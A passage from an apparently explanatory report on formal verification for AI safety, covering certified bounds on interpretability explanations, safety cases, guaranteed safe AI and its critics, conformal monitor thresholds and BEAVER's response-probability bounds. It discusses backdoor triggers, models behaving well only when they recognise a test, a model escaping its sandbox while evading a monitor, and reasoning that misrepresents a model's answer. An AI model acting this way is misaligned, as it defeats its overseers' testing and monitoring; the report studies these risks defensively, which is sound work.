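turns x* into y*. Every function therefore has an exact linear map at every non-zero input, however wildly it behaves nearby. To get a certificate, someone would have to bound the largest difference between the map and the model over an input set, which is the faithfulness gap δ again. The same applies to TensorLens, which *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes as writing a whole transformer as a single operator that depends on the input. These maps may be good explanations of individual predictions, and a verifier could try to bound their error on a small set, but the error of one in a million says nothing about how that would turn out.

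### Changing the model

The other option is to build or retrain models with MLPs in a more convenient form. Of the choices here, only plain ReLU layers restore exact linear regions, and only within the MLPs, since softmax and normalisation remain. Plain ReLU layers also perform worse than gated layers. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) cites earlier experiments in which even a bilinear layer, which has no activation function, outperformed an ordinary ReLU layer in language modelling.

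A developer could keep SwiGLU's two signals but use a ReLU for the gate, which gives ReGLU. One way to convert a trained model is to change the gate gradually. Pearce and colleagues use the more general function z·σ(βz), which is SiLU when β = 1, close to GELU when β = 1.7, and linear when β = 0. Its largest difference from ReLU is 0.28/β, so raising β to 10 would reduce the difference to 0.028. They fine-tuned a model in the opposite direction, towards β = 0, so measuring any loss in performance from moving towards ReLU would need a separate experiment. Either way, the layer still multiplies the two signals, so a ReLU gate gives quadratic pieces.

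Squared ReLU also has quadratic pieces, but its units still output exactly zero when off, so a verifier that splits at zero gets one exact case and one smooth curve. The boundaries between patterns are flat in the first layer but curve in the second, because each unit's input there is a quadratic function of the original input. Each further layer doubles the degree, so after ten layers the formula for one pattern can have degree 1,024. The cases are no longer linear programs, so a verifier would still have to use enclosures.

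Bilinear layers go furthest in giving up regions. Each hidden unit outputs u·v with no gate, so the layer has no cases at all. Any chosen output is a sum over pairs of inputs,

$$y = x^{\mathsf T}Qx=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2,$$

where Q is a symmetric matrix that comes straight from the weights. The directions q_i are its eigenvectors, at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalues λ_i give their importance. A single bilinear unit with u = v = x₁ − x₂ computes the squared distance between the two inputs. Q then has one non-zero eigenvalue, 2, and its eigenvector points along (1, −1), the difference between the inputs. In the ReLU version, one idea was divided between two regions with opposite formulas. Here a single formula covers the whole square, and the direction that explains it can be read from the weights.

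This form can also join an explanation to a proof. Suppose an explanation keeps only the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. For every input of length at most r, the error is at most

$$\delta\le|\lambda_{k+1}|\,r^2,$$

because the squares (q_i · x)² add up to no more than r². No search or case split is needed, and the input set can be large. In networks that classify handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues found that keeping a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by only about 0.01%. Many of the leading ones looked like strokes of the digit in question. In another test, the task was to work out the hidden rule behind a classifier's labels. They trained a bilinear network on the same labels, and one eigenvector showed the rule, which was similarity to a particular image of a 1 or to its negative.

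The bound covers one output of one layer. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, extend the algebra to deeper models by also replacing softmax attention with a product of two linear attention patterns. This makes the whole model a polynomial, and they can compare two such models layer by layer from their weights alone, without writing out either polynomial. Their similarity score equals 1 only if one model's output is always a positive multiple of the other's.

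To test the score, they trained a house-number classifier to output 9 when an image had a small black diamond in the corner. Comparisons on clean images didn't reveal the change, but the new score revealed it and linked it to the output for 9. This is a strong result for catching behaviour that test data doesn't trigger. But the score is an average over random Gaussian inputs, so using a score slightly below 1 to bound the worst case takes a further argument. Their largest demonstration used a two-layer language model.

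These changes reduce accuracy modestly where researchers have measured them. The table also includes Kimi K3's capped activation, which *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) compared with SwiGLU. The other figures come from Pearce and colleagues.

| Replacement for SwiGLU | Tested on | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU gate | 30-million-parameter story model | loss 1.332 instead of 1.321 |
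| Bilinear layer | the same | loss 1.337 instead of 1.321 |
| Bilinear layer, by fine-tuning | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | loss higher by about 0.05 |
| Capped activation (SiTU-GLU) | 393-million-parameter model | little change on most tests |

In the story models, the differences almost disappeared when the models were trained for the same time instead of on the same data, because the simpler layers ran faster. The TinyLlama conversion used only 400 million tokens of extra training, compared with 3 trillion originally, and the gap was still shrinking when the extra training ended. All of these models are small by current standards. NVIDIA's use of squared ReLU in Nemotron 3 Nano shows that a larger model can work without SwiGLU, but not how much performance, if any, it loses.

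Average scores can hide a loss in one ability. With the capped activation, accuracy at finding a fact planted in a long text fell from 87.8% to 69.6%, while scores on common-sense questions barely changed. The comparison used only one training run with each activation, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Transcoders avoid these drawbacks because they don't change the model. A ReLU transcoder is piecewise linear whatever activation function the MLP uses. But a proof about the model must also bound the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, so it still has to account for the MLP's smooth functions. For SwiGLU layers, this requires bounds on products, which still need to be tested.

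Many newer replacement networks don't use ReLU either. Ladner and Althoff note that the Gemma Scope collection uses JumpReLU, which outputs z above some threshold and 0 below it. JumpReLU is linear on each side of the threshold but jumps at it. A GELU or SwiGLU layer changes continuously, so if crossing a threshold makes one coordinate of a transcoder's output jump, the transcoder must be wrong by at least half the jump on one side or the other. On an input set that includes the crossing, no verifier can prove a δ smaller than half the jump.

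## What partial guarantees are worth for safety

No existing method can prove that a large language model is safe. Researchers can prove narrower statements, and they disagree about how much these help. Each kind of guarantee excludes some failures and leaves others possible:

| Guarantee limited to | What it excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A small input set | Any violation of the specification inside the set | Violations just outside it |
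| One layer | A large gap between that layer and its explanation, for the activations in the set | Real inputs that produce other activations, and harm that arises in other layers |
| One circuit | A large effect of the rest of the network on the chosen outputs | Changes in other outputs, and a wrong account of what the circuit's parts do |
| A loose δ | Errors larger than δ | A wrong answer wherever the explanation's margin is 2δ or less |
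| A probability | A failure rate above the bound, if inputs arrive in the assumed way | Rare failures, and inputs that an attacker picks |

Many results have several of these limits at once. Each bound that Ladner and Althoff proved for GPT-2 covers one layer and the activations around one reworded sentence, and δ is also large in later layers. A safety argument that uses such a bound needs other evidence to address each limit.

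### What a proof adds to testing

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests alone can't justify high confidence in an advanced AI system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A sound verifier will never certify the network on an input set that contains such a trigger, though it may well time out without finding the trigger. A test suite would probably pass the network.

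Testing also relies on a system behaving the same way in use as it does under examination. Dalrymple and colleagues worry that a system could detect some feature of the test environment and behave well only there. Current models already show signs of recognising evaluations. A proof covers every input in a set, whether or not the model would recognise it as a test. This helps only if the set includes inputs like those the model will receive in use, and a small set around an obvious test prompt does not.

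Proofs can also expose false explanations. Most of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found by sampling failed when a verifier checked nearby images. Ladner and Althoff describe how a similar failure could mislead a safety auditor who reads a language model's features. In their example, the features for one request concern cultivating a pathogen, so the auditor blocks it. After a small rewording that keeps the meaning, the strongest features concern workplace culture, so the auditor lets the request through. A proof that the pathogen features stay active under every such rewording would rule out this error.

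A third use for partial guarantees is in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as an organised and defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries with dangerous products have long relied on safety cases, and AI companies are starting to adopt them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

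OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes layers of protection: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the models, and further protections after release. A proof might fit into one of these layers. Suppose a model can reach the internet only if its sandbox fails and a monitor misses the attempt. As in ARC's example of three conditions, multiplying the failure rates gives the probability of both failures only if they are independent, and a model that can find a hole in the sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitor. A proof that the sandbox software blocks every outside connection would remove the need to assume independence, at least for attacks that go through that software.

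### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want safety arguments to rely much more on proofs. In what they call guaranteed safe AI, a system comes with a quantitative guarantee with three components. A safety specification defines which effects on the world are acceptable, a world model describes how the system's outputs cause effects, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof, a sound bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes accurate with enough computation.

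The two-unit network illustrates all three. Suppose its inputs are the reported positions of two vehicles on a track, and its output y is the distance between them. The specification is that an alarm sounds whenever the true distance is below 0.5. The world model is that each report is within 0.1 of the true position, so y can exceed the true distance by at most 0.2. An alarm that sounds whenever y is below 0.7 therefore meets the specification. If a sensor sticks, its reports can be wrong by more than 0.1, and the vehicles may collide without an alarm even though every statement about the network is still true.

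Critics focus on this dependence on the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. The talk criticizes a proposal to require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, so nobody could write the world model the proof would need.

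Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, they argue, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. It can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a guarantee that holds within it should hold in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

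This answer is fair, but small error rates can compound into a weak guarantee. If each step has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is only about 37%. Explicit assumptions are easier to audit than hidden ones, but a proof that relies on them doesn't make them more likely to be true.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports quantitative models more than proof, because bridge engineers estimate loads and add a margin for what they don't know rather than proving that a bridge will stand.

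The main attempt to put the idea into practice has since changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the Safeguarded AI programme to show that frontier AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verified gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models were improving so fast that funding specialised ones no longer made sense. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

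Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, reports that £18 million has moved from training AI models to building verification tools. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on proofs about things that AI systems produce, such as software and control systems, starting with cybersecurity. The reasons for the change do not include any failure of proofs about frontier models, but the most prominent programme in this area has still moved towards problems where people can write the specification.

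*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly includes quantitative guarantees in its research agenda, but concludes that current methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

### Specifying honesty and harm

Local robustness is easy to specify because it compares a network's outputs on similar inputs. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete account of everything humans might want in every context). Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3, roughly where the specifications in the verification competition belong.

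One way around this difficulty is to require that a model never give advice it believes to be harmful. The specification then doesn't have to include all the facts about the world, but checking it requires a reliable way to read the model's beliefs. Checking for honesty requires this too, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker doesn't believe it.

Interpretability could therefore contribute to the specification itself, but a proof would establish a property like honesty only if the interpretation were correct. Suppose researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether the model treats a statement as true. They could then specify that the model must not deny any statement the probe scores above 0.9. A verifier could in principle prove this over a set of inputs. But if the probe had learned to detect what most people believe,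 the proof would show only that the model does not deny popular beliefs on those inputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues include this kind of specification at level 4 of their scale, where formal logic refers to human concepts through uninterpreted neural networks. Their framework otherwise needs no explanation of the AI system, so probes and circuits are most useful when the property to be proved is about the model's internals.

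### How much a certified set covers

Ladner and Althoff suggest building an input set from synonyms. For each position in a sentence, they take the smallest convex set containing the vectors of all the acceptable words, then allow every combination across positions. With five choices in each of 20 positions, the set contains

$$5^{20}\approx 10^{14}$$

sentences. Testing them at a million per second would take three years, so a single proof that covered them all would be a real achievement. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows

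$$50{,}000^{20}\approx 10^{94}$$

strings of the same length. The certified set is one part in 10⁸⁰ of the total.

Most of those strings are gibberish that no user would type, so for ordinary use a better measure is the share of real requests that fall in certified sets. Call this share c. A proof excludes failures inside the sets and gives no information about the rest, so

$$P(\text{failure})\le 1-c.$$

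If certified sets cover 90% of use, the failure rate is proved to be at most 10%. For a service with a million requests a day, that allows up to 100,000 failures.

Ordinary testing gives a much tighter bound than this. If n random requests produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so 3,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.1%. Combining testing with the proof tightens the bound further. If the 3,000 tests all come from the 10% of requests outside the certified sets, the overall bound is 10% × 0.1%, or 0.01%. Reaching that bound without the proof would take 30,000 tests, ten times as many.

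The test bounds and any estimate of c assume that future requests will resemble past ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose safety record stops being a good guide because human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Attackers also break the assumption, because they choose their requests deliberately and need only one that works. A certificate for 10¹⁴ sentences leaves them nearly all of the 10⁹⁴ strings to search.

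Coverage is worth much more if the system can detect when an input is outside the certified sets. It can then refuse or hand control to a simpler system. In the example above, the uncovered 10% of requests would make the system less useful rather than less safe. Ammann describes such an arrangement for physical systems, in which a runtime monitor watches the main controller, a backup controller is ready to take over, and the proof covers the combination. This suits a controller with five inputs, where checking whether a point lies in a box takes ten comparisons. It suits a chatbot less well, because a chatbot that answered only close paraphrases of approved requests would be of little use.

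### What a small gap can hide

A small faithfulness gap δ doesn't ensure that an explanation includes the dangerous feature. Because Ladner and Althoff's δ limits each of GPT-2's 768 coordinates separately, a transcoder could omit a feature that adds δ to the size of every coordinate and still pass. The total length of the omitted vector would be

$$\sqrt{768}\,\delta\approx 28\,\delta,$$

and a later unit whose weights pointed in the same direction would receive all of it. A bound that looks negligible in each coordinate can therefore leave room for a strong signal. Bounding the length of the error as well would reduce the problem, as would checking the directions that later layers are most sensitive to. Neither would help with a harmful feature that the transcoder reproduces accurately but that somebody has labelled wrongly.

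This is one way certificates can create false confidence. A manager who hears that a model's explanation is "formally verified" may not ask for the value of δ or the size of the input set. The maintainer of Hypothesis objects most to this kind of overclaiming, but otherwise considers formal verification a useful part of a varied research programme.

A customer may also be unable to tell whether a proof applies to the product they are using. Ammann points out that anyone who didn't do the verification needs good reason to think the proof concerns this particular system. Anyone with the model's weights can rerun the check, but people who use the model over the internet have to trust the company that runs it.

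### Weaker guarantees for larger models

Some methods give up certainty, or give up covering a set of inputs, in exchange for working on much larger models. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p > 1/2, the vote can't change when the input moves by less than

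$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, r is about 1.16. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, this is enough to change every value by 0.02, or about five steps of brightness.

The argument works for any classifier, whatever its size or activation function, because it treats the network as a black box. But the certificate applies to the vote, not to the network itself, and it has a small chance of being wrong because developers can only estimate p by sampling. Text is harder to certify because random changes to words can destroy their meaning. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) cites several attempts to certify language models statistically by changing either the tokens or the vectors that represent them.

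Conformal methods can limit how often a monitor misses harmful outputs. Suppose a monitor gives each output a score for harm, and its developers have 999 examples of harmful outputs. If they set the alarm threshold at the tenth-lowest score among these examples, the chance that the next harmful output scores below it is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This holds for any monitor, because the new example's score is equally likely to fall in any position among the other 999, but a poor monitor will raise many false alarms. The guarantee fails if the next harmful output comes from a different source than the examples, which an attacker would try to arrange.

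Wadhwa and colleagues' method, BEAVER, bounds the probability that a language model's response to a fixed prompt meets a specification. The bounds have no sampling error, and the method works for models with up to 70 billion parameters. The specification can be any deterministic program that checks a finished response. BEAVER explores the possible responses as a tree, always extending the most likely unfinished one, and separately adds up the probabilities of the responses that pass and those that fail.

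Suppose the probabilities of the passing responses add up to 0.55, those of the failing ones to 0.15, and those of the unexplored ones to 0.30. The true chance of passing is then between 0.55 and 0.85. The bounds are valid at every step, so the search can stop at any time. This is branch and bound again, with partial sentences as the cases, and it doesn't use linear regions or activations.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the chance of passing is below 0.9, and otherwise safe. In the example, BEAVER can already certify the prompt as risky with 30% of the probability unexplored. To certify a prompt as safe, it must find passing responses that add up to at least 0.9, which usually takes longer. They tried it on 300 prompts per task, most of which combined a difficult request with instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour:

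| Model | Toxic text: risky, safe, unsettled | Insecure code: risky, safe, unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54, 142, 104 | 103, 54, 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281, 1, 18 | 117, 59, 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262, 0, 38 | 120, 19, 161 |
| Qwen3-30B | 93, 74, 133 | 97, 57, 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279, 1, 20 | 155, 25, 120 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. On toxic text, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as a method that sampled responses and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. That comparison overstates BEAVER's advantage, because ordinary statistics would also work well here. For Llama, at least 76% of the probability on an average prompt went to toxic responses. On such a prompt, about 15 of 20 random responses would be toxic, which would be almost impossible if the true rate were 10%. Drawing 20 responses of 32 tokens takes 640 runs of the model, not many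 more than the 511 that BEAVER needed on average. BEAVER's advantage is that its bounds are certain, which matters most when a decision is close or someone wants to check the result.

A prompt that BEAVER certifies as safe may still produce a bad response one time in ten. The verdict also depends on the program that checks the responses. For toxicity, this was another neural network, Detoxify, so its mistakes become part of the specification. The guarantee covers only the given prompt, one sampling setting, and responses of at most 32 tokens (16 in the task about leaking email addresses).

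Longer answers are the main obstacle. On the two tasks in the table, BEAVER did not explore partial responses with a probability below 0.001. If a model's most likely token always had a probability of 0.9, even its most likely response would fall below that limit after 66 tokens, which is a short paragraph.

BEAVER can also test how well a model's chain of thought predicts its answer. Reasoning models write out this chain before they answer, and reviewers often read it to judge a model's safety. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains from two such models and bounded what the answer would be after each one. When the code drafted in the chain passed the security check, the answer was still certifiably risky for 22% of chains in one model and 49% in the other. For chains that included a decision to refuse a toxic request, the rates were only 5.8% and 3.0%. There were only ten prompts per task,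 so these rates may not generalise. The result is still a proof about explanations in models of useful size, and for code those explanations were often a poor guide to the answer.

### Where partial guarantees are useful now

The software around a model is the easiest place to start. Engineers can already write a specification such as "No program in this sandbox can open a connection to an address outside this list" without a theory of honesty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists containment measures and AI-written code among the targets for formal verification. Ammann cites a good precedent in HACMS, an American military programme that put verified components such as the operating-system kernel seL4 into vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, where they withstood sustained attacks by testers. Proofs like these don't use the methods for neural networks.

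Small controllers are the best application for the neural-network methods. They have few inputs, engineers can state what the controllers must do, and a backup can take over when conditions leave the certified set. The stability proofs by Yarbrough and colleagues are a good example.

BEAVER could be useful where a language model makes short decisions. An agent's next command may be only a dozen tokens long, and a simple program can check it against a list of forbidden actions. Developers could then bound the chance of a forbidden command in a fixed set of important situations. The bound would not cover other situations, and an agent that harms someone through a series of permitted commands would pass the check.

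Probes are within reach too, even on the largest models. The last step of CROWN is enough for a linear probe, whose score is a weighted sum of activations. If each activation can change by up to r, the score can change by at most

$$r\sum_i |w_i|.$$

If a linear probe has 768 weights of size 0.05 and each of its inputs changes by at most r = 0.01, its score changes by at most 0.384, so a score more than 0.384 above the alarm threshold will stay above it. For a probe with a hidden layer of ReLUs, a verifier can provide the same kind of guarantee, as α,β-CROWN did for the sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition.

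A proof about a probe alone starts at the activations the probe reads, so the language model's size and SwiGLU layers don't affect the proof. It could show, for instance, that the small changes in activations caused by moving the model to lower-precision hardware won't change the probe's output. But attackers control only the model's input text, so proving that no rewording of a request gets past the probe would require bounding what all the earlier layers do with that text.
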